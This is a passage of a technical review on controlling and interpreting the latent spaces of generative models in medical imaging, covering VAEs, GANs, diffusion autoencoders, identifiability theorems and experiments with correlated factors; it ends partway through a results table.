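# Controlling and interpreting the latent spaces of generative models in clinical imaging, and the risks of relying on them

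## Latent spaces, clinical factors and the promise of transparency

A generative model of medical images is a neural network that learns from a collection of scans to produce new images resembling them. Many of these models can also reduce a scan to a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and rebuild the scan from it. The latent space is the space of all such codes. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to arrange latent spaces so that one number in the code, or one direction in the space, tracks one property of the patient, such as the volume of a heart chamber or the severity of a fracture. A clinician could then increase that number to see how the image changes, read it as a measurement, or use it to find out what a diagnostic program responds to.

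Latent numbers are hard to label because patients' properties are often correlated. An enlarged heart, an old infarct (the scar of a heart attack) and advanced age often occur together, so a number that tracks one will tend to track the others. A label on a latent number is therefore a hypothesis with several parts.

### From a heart scan to 64 numbers and back

Take a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan of the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood around the body. Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Attri-VAE*, cropped or padded each scan to a cube of 80 × 80 × 80 points, so that one heart is 512,000 brightness values. An encoder network reduces these to 64 numbers. A decoder network expands the 64 back into a full cube, and training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt heart looks like the original. With 8,000 times fewer values than the scan, the code has room only for regularities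 that many hearts share. (Attri-VAE also ties chosen numbers to clinical measurements during training; in a plain model none of the 64 has a name.)

The underlying design is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder does not output 64 exact values. For each number it gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and during training the decoder receives a random draw from that range. In the version that most medical work uses, the quantity to minimise is

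$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta \times \text{KL}$$

The reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt image lies from the original. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's ranges lie from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For a single latent number it comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

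If the encoder gives μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every patient, that latent number carries no information and adds no penalty. A number that places one patient precisely, at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, adds a penalty of about 3.8. Training therefore keeps only the information about a heart that improves the picture by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty also pulls the codes of different patients towards zero, which keeps them close together, so a code halfway between two of them tends to decode into something that still looks like a heart. Cetin and colleagues moved in a straight line from the code of a thin-walled heart to that of a thick-walled one and got a smooth series in between.

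The weight β sets how strongly the model is penalised for passing information through the latent code. In the original VAE it is 1. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) showed the effect of a higher β on toy images of a single blurred spot, which differed only in the spot's horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1, the model spread the two positions over four latent numbers, and small steps in the code sometimes made the spot jump or appear twice. With β = 150, it used two numbers. However, a high β lets less information through, which makes reconstructions worse.

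Burgess and colleagues also studied which information a model keeps when its latent space has limited capacity. With very little capacity, a model of simple shapes records only their position. As capacity grows, it adds size, outline and rotation, roughly in order of how much each reduces the error in the picture. A small scar in the heart occupies few of the 512,000 points, so a model may well drop it long before it drops the heart's position in the frame.

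Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed a different approach, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator turns random codes into images, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates whether an image came from the training data. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator is wrong. In *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications*, Fragemann, Ardizzone and colleagues (2022) report that GANs produce very good images but are unstable to train, while VAEs tend to produce blurry images.

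A GAN has no encoder, so using one to study a patient's own scan requires finding a code that reproduces the scan, and the result may be inaccurate. In *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues (2021) trained a separate encoder to find codes for StyleGAN, a GAN whose codes hold 512 numbers. The encoder worked well on knee X-rays and less well on microscope images of lymph nodes. The researchers suspect that the GAN fails to generate what was rare in its training set, which is a problem because the rare case is often the one a doctor wants to look at.

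Diffusion models make an image by removing noise step by step, starting from pure noise. To train one, researchers add a known amount of noise to a real image and have the network predict that noise, over perhaps a thousand noise levels. One variant has no randomness in its steps, so it can also run backwards, from a given image to the noise that would regenerate it. Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Diffusion Autoencoders* that this noise encodes the image almost exactly but is nearly meaningless as a code, since moving gradually between two such codes does not change one image smoothly into the other. Their diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder that produces a compact code of 512 numbers and leaves the remaining detail to the noise. When they fixed the compact code of a photographed face and drew fresh noise, only details such as hair and skin changed.

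Ometto and colleagues built a three-dimensional version for moving heart scans from UK Biobank, a large British research collection. According to the review *Transcending the Annotation Bottleneck* (2026), it produced 182 latent measurements, and an analysis found 89 regions of the genome significantly associated with them. These associations are good evidence that the measurements reflect biology, but a cardiologist can't learn from them what any one measurement represents.

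### Clinical factors, and what it means to separate them

A clinical factor, often called an "attribute" in papers, is a property of the patient, disease or scan that affects the image, such as age, ventricle volume, fracture grade or scanner type. Burgess and colleagues call a code disentangled when each latent number is sensitive to one factor and relatively unaffected by the rest. A code is entangled when its numbers mix several factors.

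Researchers usually inspect a latent space with a latent traversal. They encode one scan, hold 63 of its 64 latent numbers fixed, change the remaining one in small steps from, say, −3 to 3, and decode at each step. In the heart model, a traversal along the number that Cetin and colleagues tied to left-ventricular volume produces a row of hearts whose chamber grows from left to right. More generally, latent control means changing a latent code, or the factor values fed to a model, to change one clinical factor in the image.

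Fragemann and colleagues consider inspection by eye ineffective and subjective, but they found no agreed definition to replace it. One common scheme requires that each latent number respond to only one factor (disentanglement in the narrow sense), that each factor be stored in only one number (completeness), and that the code contain the factor (informativeness). A model can satisfy one of these criteria and fail another. For example, a model that stores an angle as a sine and a cosine fails completeness because the angle takes up two numbers, even though neither number mixes the angle with another factor. Do and Tran's rival scheme uses information theory and requires that two latent variables carry no redundant information about the image.

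That last demand is hard to meet in cardiac imaging. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, note that the factors behind complex data may not be independent, and that forcing independence on the code can discard information about how they depend on each other. Ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle expels with each beat, is one example. A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after contracting has an ejection fraction of 58%. If the full volume rises to 150 ml and the volume after contraction stays at 50 ml, the ejection fraction becomes 67%. If the ejection fraction stays at 58% instead, the volume after contraction has to rise too. Anyone who wants to change "volume alone" must therefore specify which of the other two quantities stays fixed. The images alone cannot settle this, because a theorem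 rules out learning the right separation from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

### Three uses of a latent factor

Editing images is the most direct use. A researcher with too few scans of enlarged hearts can make more by enlarging the hearts in existing scans, and Cetin and colleagues suggest generating whole virtual cohorts to reduce the burden of recruiting patients for trials. Only the resulting images matter for these uses.

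In regression, the aim is to predict a clinical value from the latent code. *Assessing the Impact of Blood Pressure on Cardiac Function Using Interpretable Biomarkers* (2019) describes a VAE with an extra loss term that ties its latent space to systolic blood pressure. The inputs were heart measurements from MRI, not the images themselves. The researchers could also use the model's decoder to see which heart measurements go with a given pressure.

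The remaining use is to explain the output of a classifier, a program that assigns a diagnosis or a risk to a scan. Here researchers look for the movement in latent space that changes the output, and decode images along the way. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, do this for chest X-rays with one line of calculus. Write $z$ for the patient's code, $D$ for the decoder and $f$ for the classifier:

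$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda \, \frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}$$

The derivative gives the direction in which the classifier's output rises fastest, and λ sets how far to move in that direction. The same calculation on raw pixels would produce an adversarial attack, a change too faint to see that still flips the classifier's prediction. Generating the image through the decoder limits the change to what the decoder can produce.

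*Interpretable Deep Models for Cardiac Resynchronisation Therapy Response Prediction* (Puyol-Antón, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a VAE to predict which patients with diseased heart muscle would respond to resynchronisation, a treatment with a special pacemaker. The model found 88% of the responders and correctly ruled out 84% of the others. It could also show how a patient's heart images would change as the prediction switched from one outcome to the other.

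### Why supporters expect transparency

The established way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, which colours each region of the scan by its influence on the output. Grad-CAM, a popular method, produces coarse maps because it takes them from a late layer of the network and stretches them to the size of the scan. Supporters of latent methods have a more fundamental objection, that showing which regions influenced the output doesn't explain why they did. *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification* (Clough, Oksuz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that mistakes a dog for a cat, where a map that highlights the dog doesn't explain the mistake. The paper also cites evidence that some widely used heat-map methods depend on neither the model's parameters nor its training data.

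A bright patch over the left ventricle on a heart scan could mean that the chamber is too large, that the wall is too thin or that there is a scar. A latent traversal should show which. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the difference between the "where" and the "what".

Schutte and colleagues offer perhaps the most persuasive example. They used a classifier that graded osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. For one patient, the heat map highlighted the outer side of the joint. The traversal towards a worse grade showed the gap between the bones narrowing and bony spurs growing at the edges, both of which radiologists already look for. They then compared the synthetic series with the same patient's real X-rays from 12, 24 and 72 months later and judged the progression biologically plausible. This is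 only one patient, and more an illustration than a test, but it shows why people hope these methods can explain a classifier's output through features that clinicians can name and therefore dispute.

It can also reveal flaws in the model. Lang and colleagues found that a classifier predicting low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye responded to eye makeup, and that a chest X-ray classifier was more likely to report an abnormality when the film was underexposed. They treat makeup and exposure as confounders. Strictly, a confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated. In their workflow, a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists reviews every such finding as a hypothesis, and Lang and colleagues state explicitly that the workflow was not designed to infer causes.

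Clough and colleagues tried to quantify the same idea. Their classifier detected coronary artery disease from 50-frame sequences of heart outlines. They found the direction inside the classifier that best separates people with a low value of a familiar measurement from people with a high one, then checked whether a small step in that direction raised the classifier's disease score. The score rose in 99.6% of test cases for a low peak filling rate (how fast the ventricle refills), 78.2% for a low ejection fraction, and 58.2% for a low atrial filling rate, which is not far above chance. These results seem reassuring because cardiologists trust these measurements, but I have two reservations about treating them as a full account of how the classifier makes its predictions.

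Filling and ejection tend to fail together in a diseased heart, so a latent direction fitted to one will also capture some of the other. The method also relied on outlines of the heart. When the team trained the model on the MRI scans instead, it classified about as well, but the decoded images were too blurred to interpret.

### What "this dimension is ventricle volume" asserts

Suppose the seventh of the 64 numbers carries the label "ventricle volume". Five separate claims hide in the label:

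1. The code predicts volume. From the seventh number of a new patient, one can estimate the size of the real chamber.
2. Moving the code changes volume. Raise the number, decode, measure the chamber in the new image, and it is larger.
3. Nothing else changes. Scar, image contrast and apparent age stay as they were.
4. The resulting image is anatomically possible.
5. The diagnostic model uses volume, and not something that merely accompanies it.

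The first claim concerns the encoder and the second the decoder, and one can be true of a model without the other. Cetin and colleagues scored how well a single latent number predicted each factor, with a maximum of 1, and found 0.93 for age and 0.98 for gender. But changing those numbers did not visibly change the images, so a reader who saw only the scores would wrongly believe that the model offered control over age.

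Claims 3 and 4 conflict. If a chamber grows, the wall around it has to stretch thinner, gain muscle or push outwards. If everything else is held fixed, the result is a heart that could not exist in a body. To be workable, the third claim must therefore allow changes that result from a larger chamber while still forbidding those that merely accompany it in the data, such as a scar that appears because the large hearts in the training set happened to be infarcted. Telling the two apart requires a causal account of the heart. Counterfactual inference, which estimates how this patient's image would look if one factor were different, starts from such an account.

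The fifth claim is about a different program, the classifier. If a traversal enlarges the ventricle and flips the diagnosis, the flip may come from something else that changed in the image, so it does not prove that the classifier relies on volume. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that when any method brings in a second model, the edited image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator learned as a normal image, or an artefact of the search. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) objects that existing methods give limited insight into which factors drive the flip, and proposes disentangled codes, which leads back to claims 2 and 3. A traversal can also leave out the features the classifier uses, because, as Cohen and colleagues warn, a decoder with too little expressive power cannot represent them. The real reason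 for the classifier's decision is then missing from the series, and a clinician may accept a plausible substitute.

### Scores and kinds of evidence

Four automatic scores recur in this literature. LPIPS measures the perceptual difference between two images by comparing how a pretrained network responds to each. FID measures the distance between sets of real and generated images, using the mean and spread of such network responses. KID measures the same kind of distance without assuming that the responses follow a bell curve. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lower is better for the first three. None of these scores measures anatomy, such as the size of a ventricle, so a sharp, realistic image of a heart of the wrong size can have an excellent FID.

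Theorems can establish which factors are recoverable from which data for every model at once, but only where the data meet their assumptions. Experiments on artificial images allow a direct check of the first three claims because the experimenter chose the true factors, though these images are much simpler than images of a heart. Patient images show real anatomy but have no known true factors to check against. Nobody has a scan of the same patient on the same day with a larger ventricle, and Munroe and colleagues conclude that counterfactual images cannot be validated. Researchers instead use a pseudo-oracle, a second classifier that predicts the factor from the edited image, but it may share the generator's errors.

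Audits of diagnostic classifiers bear on the fifth claim. They are most convincing when the auditors already know of a shortcut and can check whether the method finds it. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Clinicians can judge realism. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. Such ratings bear on the fourth claim but not the fifth. Clinicians can also show whether an explanation helps them catch errors, as when Cohen and colleagues gave two radiologists 240 predictions, half of them wrong. Only clinical use can show whether any of this improves patient care.

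## Mathematical limits on separating factors

A VAE trained on unlabelled scans can fit the images perfectly, with codes whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed, and still mix age, anatomy and scanner type in every coordinate. Mathematicians have known the reason since the 1990s, and it limits what anyone can conclude from a latent space learned from images alone.

### Two codes for the same images

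Imagine heart scans that differ in only two respects, wall thickness $a$ and image brightness $b$. Both are standardised, so each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, and they vary independently. One model stores $a$ and $b$ as its two latent numbers. A second model turns the axes by 45 degrees and stores

$$r = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad s = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}$$

A patient with ordinary brightness and a wall two standard deviations thicker than average has the code (2, 0) in the first model and (1.41, −1.41) in the second. The second decoder reverses the rotation, using $a = (r-s)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (r+s)/\sqrt2$, and then produces the same image as the first. The rotated codes also meet the bell-curve requirement. Both $r$ and $s$ have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent because they are jointly bell-shaped.

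But each unit step along $r$ thickens the wall and brightens the image by 0.71 each. LPIPS and FID can't detect the difference because they depend only on the images, which are the same.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same thing happens with independent factors of any distribution that has a density. Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be two or more factors whose joint density is the product of their separate densities, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, from the range of $z$ onto itself, for which

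$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \ \text{ (almost everywhere)}, \qquad f(z) \text{ has the same distribution as } z$$

The condition on the derivatives means that the factors are completely entangled, so a change in any one factor changes every coordinate of the new code. The condition on the distribution means that a decoder built on $f(z)$ can generate exactly the same images with the same frequencies, so someone who has only the images cannot tell which of the two codes produced them.

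The proof reduces every case to the rotation above. It converts each factor to its percentile in the population, converts the percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve, rotates the resulting values with a matrix that has no zero entries, and then reverses the two conversions. With the 45-degree rotation, a patient at the 97.7th percentile for one factor and the 50th for the other gets new values at the 92nd and 8th percentiles. Infinitely many matrices work, so there are infinitely many entangled codes.

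This result applies to arbitrary generative models, and Locatello and colleagues do not claim that separation is impossible in practice, because real images have structure that a method may exploit. Such a method relies on assumptions about both the model and the data set, which they call inductive biases and want researchers to state. Their proof covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

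They also point out that this would not surprise specialists in independent component analysis (ICA). ICA tries to recover separate sources from mixtures, such as individual voices from recordings made by several microphones in a crowded room. When each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, this works as long as at most one source follows a bell curve, because two bell-curve sources can be rotated into each other, as above. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that this guarantee no longer holds when the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

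Any two measurements from a scan can be converted into two independent numbers. The first measurement is replaced by its percentile among all patients, and the second by its percentile among patients who share the same value of the first. Starting with the second measurement generally gives a different independent pair. Independence between the coordinates of a code is therefore no evidence that they match the clinical factors. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit recipe for codes that are completely entangled with each other.

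A model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, up to harmless relabelling or rescaling. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) showed that no VAE is identifiable if its prior, the distribution it assumes for the codes before it encodes any image, is the same for every patient, as it is in standard VAEs.

### When the factors are correlated

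With independent factors, the disentangled model is at least one of those that fit the data perfectly. Correlated factors can remove it from the list. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved this under four assumptions:

- The model's prior is fixed and factorised, meaning that its coordinates are independent.
- The true factors are not independent.
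- A smooth, reversible function turns the true distribution of the factors into the prior.
- The learned decoder consists of a learned relabelling of the code followed by the true process that turns factors into images.

According to their Proposition 1, the model can reach the best possible likelihood (the probability it gives to the data) if and only if its code is entangled. This is because each latent number in a disentangled code is a function of one factor, so independent latent numbers would imply independent factors, but the factors are not independent.

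The brain's ventricles, for example, are fluid-filled cavities that widen as the surrounding tissue shrinks with age. Suppose that age and ventricle volume, both standardised, follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8 (an illustrative value, not a measurement). A scatter plot of patients then forms a long, thin ellipse. The variance is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 along its main axis, where age and volume rise together, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 across it, where one rises as the other falls. Moving one standard deviation along the main axis, a distance of √1.8 = 1.34, raises age and volume by 1.34/√2 = 0.95 each.

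A VAE could use these two axes as its latent numbers, and the fit would be perfect. It could also use others:

| Code | One step of the first number | One step of the second number | Correlation it generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal axes | age +0.95, volume +0.95 | age +0.32, volume −0.32 | 0.8 |
| Age first | age +1, volume +0.8 | volume +0.6 | 0.8 |
| Volume first | volume +1, age +0.8 | age +0.6 | 0.8 |
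| Disentangled | age +1 | volume +1 | 0 |

The disentangled code goes wrong because it generates patients who hardly exist. Consider someone two standard deviations older than average whose ventricles are two standard deviations smaller. The independent prior gives this combination a density proportional to $e^{-4}$. In the real population the point lies far out along the narrow axis, and the density is proportional to $e^{-20}/0.6$. The ratio is

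$$0.6 \times e^{16} \approx 5.3 \text{ million}$$

Suppose age and ventricular volume have a correlation of 0.8. For a patient two standard deviations above average in both, which is a fairly common combination, a prior that treats them as independent gives only about a tenth of the true density. If they were independent, one patient in 40 would be more than one standard deviation older than average and have ventricles more than one standard deviation smaller than average. With the correlation, the proportion is about one in 18,000.

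The pressure towards entanglement can be measured by the log-likelihood that the best disentangled model loses, which in the example is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.8^2) = 0.51$ per patient. This assumes that a scan reveals both factors exactly; if age shows only faintly in the image, the loss is smaller. The loss is modest next to the KL penalty of about 3.8 in the earlier example of a precisely placed patient. Other features of the model might outweigh it, and Träuble and colleagues write only that methods of this kind "might have a bias" against disentanglement. They did, however, find directions much like the principal axes in the best-scoring model they trained on strongly correlated toy images, one of 4,260 models in their study.

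### Causes and accidents

Proposition 1 defines entanglement broadly, counting a code as entangled if its table of derivatives has any nonzero entries off the diagonal after reordering. This includes the "age first" code, which is hardly defective. If ageing widens the ventricles and causes unrelated to age account for the remaining variation, the code matches the biology. Its first number is age together with the effects of age. Its second is ventricle volume relative to the volume expected at that age, which is arguably more useful to a neurologist than raw volume.

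A prediction of how a patient's brain will look in twenty years should show larger ventricles, because ventricles grow with age. A fully disentangled code would change the brain's age but leave the ventricles at their current size.

The same numbers in the table could instead describe disease severity and image sharpness. Suppose one hospital treats the most severe cases and also owns the newest scanner, so that severity and sharpness have a correlation of 0.8 across the data set. An edit that makes the disease worse should leave the sharpness unchanged, because the two are linked only through the hospital's choice of patients and equipment. The disentangled code is therefore the right one here, even though it fits the training data worst.

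Träuble and colleagues, who allow for correlations that arise from both direct effects and unobserved confounders, give three reasons for keeping a data set's correlations out of the code. The code should still work in a population where the correlation is different. Users should be able to change one factor without the other, as when they imagine someone with longer feet but the same height. Fairness is also hard to achieve when a decision must not depend on a protected characteristic, such as sex, but the code mixes that characteristic with other factors. These reasons are convincing for scanners but less so for ageing, because a clinician would not normally ask how a brain ages with its ventricles held fixed.

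Researchers cannot determine from the joint distribution alone which case applies, or even the direction of the effect. The "volume first" code fits the distribution as well as the "age first" code, although expanding ventricles do not cause ageing. They need outside knowledge or an intervention.

Researchers can intervene on the scanner by imaging the same people on several machines, as in the "travelling-head" brain MRI collection *ON-Harmony*. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) describes a model with one code for anatomy and another for acquisition, the way the scan was made, and reports how each varied across these repeated scans. The person's identity explained 72.6% of the variance in the raw images and 75.5% in the anatomy code, while scanner hardware explained 13.7% and 11.0%. In the acquisition code, scanner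 hardware explained 46.1%. The acquisition code clearly captures the scanner, but most of the scanner's effect on the raw images also remains in the anatomy code, which would have been hard to detect without repeated scans of the same people.

### Labels, groups and paired scans

The impossibility theorem applies to images with no accompanying information. Clinical scans rarely lack such information, and three kinds of it can restore identifiability.

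Labels are the most direct way to separate factors. If training scans come with the patient's age, a measured ventricle volume and the scanner type, a researcher can tie a latent number to each. Träuble and colleagues also found that a very small number of labels can realign an entangled code after training. Hospitals record age, sex and scanner almost routinely, but measurements and severity grades take work, and readers may disagree about a grade. Unrecorded factors can still mix as freely as before. Labels also don't supply missing combinations of factors. In a data set of 10,000 brains with the correlation above, one would expect fewer than one patient in that corner of high age and small ventricles, so an edited image showing that combination is an extrapolation even if the labels are good.

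Khemakhem and colleagues let the prior depend on an auxiliary variable $u$ that is observed alongside each image, such as a class label or a time index. Under certain conditions, the resulting model, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), recovers the factors up to reordering and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each.

First, the factors must be independent once $u$ is known. This holds if $u$ is the hospital and the hospital is the only reason severity and sharpness are correlated. It fails for age and ventricle volume, which remain correlated within every hospital. The iVAE could at best recover the independent causes behind them, which are age itself and ventricle volume relative to age.

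Different codes must also produce different images, apart from random noise that does not depend on the code. This rules out factors that leave no trace in the scan, such as a lesion too faint for the scanner to pick up.

The variable $u$ must take enough values, and the factors' distributions must vary enough between them. With $n$ latent numbers and $k$ adjustable quantities per number, the theorem requires $nk + 1$ values. Two latent numbers whose mean and spread both vary therefore require five groups of patients. For a model with 64 latent numbers, such as Attri-VAE, the same calculation gives 129 groups. If each group is a hospital, that is more than most imaging studies have. A finely graded variable such as age in months would take enough values, but the factors' distributions must still vary enough between them.

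The kind of variation also matters. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that if the factors have bell-shaped distributions and only their means differ between groups, rotated codes fit as well as the true one. This is a serious restriction in medicine. If five hospitals have patients with different average ages and ventricle volumes but the same spread around each average, the 45-degree problem returns despite the extra information.

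In simulations that met the theorem's conditions, with five sources and 40 groups of 1,000 samples, the iVAE's latent variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the sources from the same data. This is good evidence for the theorem but weak evidence about patient data, because the researchers generated the simulated data to meet the theorem's conditions. The published paper also extended the theorem to discrete observations, but the researchers later found an error in that proof and withdrew the extension.

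The iVAE guarantee also depends on ideal conditions, which *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists as an infinitely flexible generative model, an encoder family that contains the true answer, infinite data, and training that finds the global optimum. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) adds that the theory does not specify how many samples are enough. The theorem therefore gives no bound on the error for a study with 300 patients.

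The remaining option is to use paired images. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) study pairs that share some factors and differ in the others, such as two nearby frames of a film, in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. Nobody has to label which factors changed. The shared factors should have the same latent values in both images, so with enough pairs that share different combinations of factors, each factor's coordinate can be identified separately.

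Follow-up scans resemble such pairs, since a patient's sex and much of the anatomy stay the same between visits while disease and scanner may change, but they do not fully meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent across the population, which rules out correlated clinical factors. It also assumes that the new values of the changed factors are unrelated to the old ones, whereas a tumour next year depends heavily on the tumour this year. Finally, the number of changed factors must be known and the same in every pair.

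The theorem also requires that, for every factor, there is some chance that two randomly chosen pairs have only that shared factor in common. This is possible with three factors and one change per pair. If one pair shares age and volume and another shares volume and scanner, they have only volume in common. With ten factors and one change per pair, each pair shares nine, so any two pairs have at least eight shared factors in common. Taken as written, the theorem therefore requires nearly half the factors to change in each pair, whereas two scans of the same person would ideally differ in fewer.

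Locatello and colleagues concede that their assumptions may not hold in practice and use the proof mainly as a guide for designing algorithms. Their practical algorithm estimates from the data how many factors have changed. It worked reliably on several benchmark data sets, including one of photographs of a real robot arm. However, the joints of a robot arm can vary much more freely than a patient's characteristics.

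### Assumptions about how factors change the image

Newer results replace assumptions about the patients with assumptions about the pictures. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that even dependent factors are identifiable without labels under two main conditions. The first is orthogonality. Nudge one factor slightly and record how every pixel changes, then do the same with another factor. Multiply the two patterns pixel by pixel and add up the results, and the sum must be zero:

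$$\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial x}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

The second condition is that every combination of factor values can occur, even if some are rare. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a ball on a rectangular field. The ball's position can be given as distances along two sides or as a direction and a distance from one point, and both descriptions satisfy orthogonality. But some distances from that point are possible only toward a corner. Every combination of values is possible only when the coordinates are distances along the sides, so the second condition selects that description. A further technical condition excludes changes that appear only when several factors vary together.

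This result is consistent with the earlier theorems. Locatello and colleagues allowed any decoder, whereas the orthogonality condition excludes most of them. Träuble and colleagues assumed a factorised prior, while Simon and colleagues let their model learn the dependence between factors. In 720 training runs on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors, models without the orthogonality constraint consistently failed to recover the factors. Models with the constraint often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones.

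The result also helps to explain why VAEs sometimes separate factors when the impossibility theorem gives no reason to expect it. A standard encoder outputs a separate spread for each latent number. Suppose a heart scan determines wall thickness to within 0.1 and brightness to within 0.5. After the 45-degree turn, both numbers are uncertain by 0.36 and their errors have a correlation of 0.92, which such an encoder can't represent. The training loss therefore favours the unturned code. If the scan determined both factors equally well, the loss would favour neither code. Simon and colleagues tested the idea by giving a β-VAE a more flexible encoder distribution, and its disentanglement score on images of simple 3D shapes fell from 0.53 to 0.18, out of a maximum of 1.

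Orthogonality is doubtful for many clinical factors. Ageing and hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, both widen the ventricles, so they change many of the same pixels in the same direction. Some combinations of factors are also impossible by definition, so no dataset will contain them. A heart's ejection fraction, for example, is calculated from two volumes, so only two of these three quantities can vary independently. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, make the same point with an electrical circuit, where voltage is always current times resistance.

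*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) likewise allows almost any correlation between factors but restricts how the factors affect pixels. In the simplest case, each factor controls a separate set of pixels. A less strict version allows two factors to overlap if neither one's pixels include all of the other's and their effects meet certain sparsity conditions. A scar in the heart and a pacemaker lead elsewhere in the chest might qualify. A scanner setting that changes the contrast everywhere would not, because its pixels include those of every other factor. The paper also gives criteria that don't depend on separate regions, but someone would still have to show that one of them holds for ageing, disease and scanner effects in real scans.

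It is also hard to check whether a trained model has found the true factors. A common score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent number with the factor it matches best and averages the correlations. Joshi and colleagues proved that as the factors become highly correlated, the score approaches 1 even for a code that linearly mixes them. For example, suppose the first latent number is 60% age and 40% ventricle volume, and the second is 40% age and 60% ventricle volume. The MCC is 0.83 if age and volume are independent, but 0.97 if their correlation is 0.8.

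Small samples also inflate the score. In one of their tests, with two samples per latent number, codes made of random noise scored 0.83. They warn that the MCC becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten samples per latent number, so a 64-number code would need at least 640 labelled scans.

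## Experiments where the true factors are known

Träuble and colleagues proved that when factors are correlated, the best-fitting model with independent latent numbers is entangled. The proof does not establish how much mixing ordinary training produces. To measure this, researchers start with artificial images in which every combination of factors is equally common. They select a training set from these images in which two factors are correlated, train a model on it, and then check, without a pseudo-oracle, which latent numbers carry which factor.

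### Thousands of models of shapes and robot arms

Träuble and colleagues used three collections of images: dSprites (flat white shapes), Shapes3D (a coloured object in a room) and MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm). From these they made five training sets, each with one correlated pair of factors. With both factors on a scale from 0 to 1, they sampled combinations according to

$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

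A small σ keeps the two values close together. The experiments used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, which correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16 for factors that vary continuously. All other factors varied independently.

The study used six kinds of VAE, each with ten latent dimensions and a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. Training each kind with six settings and five random seeds gave 180 models for each combination of training set and correlation strength, or 2,880 across all combinations. Another 1,380 models were trained on paired images, for a total of 4,260.

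To score the mixing, the researchers trained decision trees to predict each factor from the latent numbers and recorded how heavily each prediction relied on each number. They then removed these dependencies, weakest first. The score for two factors is the dependency strength at which they stopped being linked through shared latent numbers, so a high score means that predictions of both factors rely heavily on shared numbers.

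| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Shapes3D: colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D: colour and viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.09–0.10 |
| dSprites: orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two joints of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

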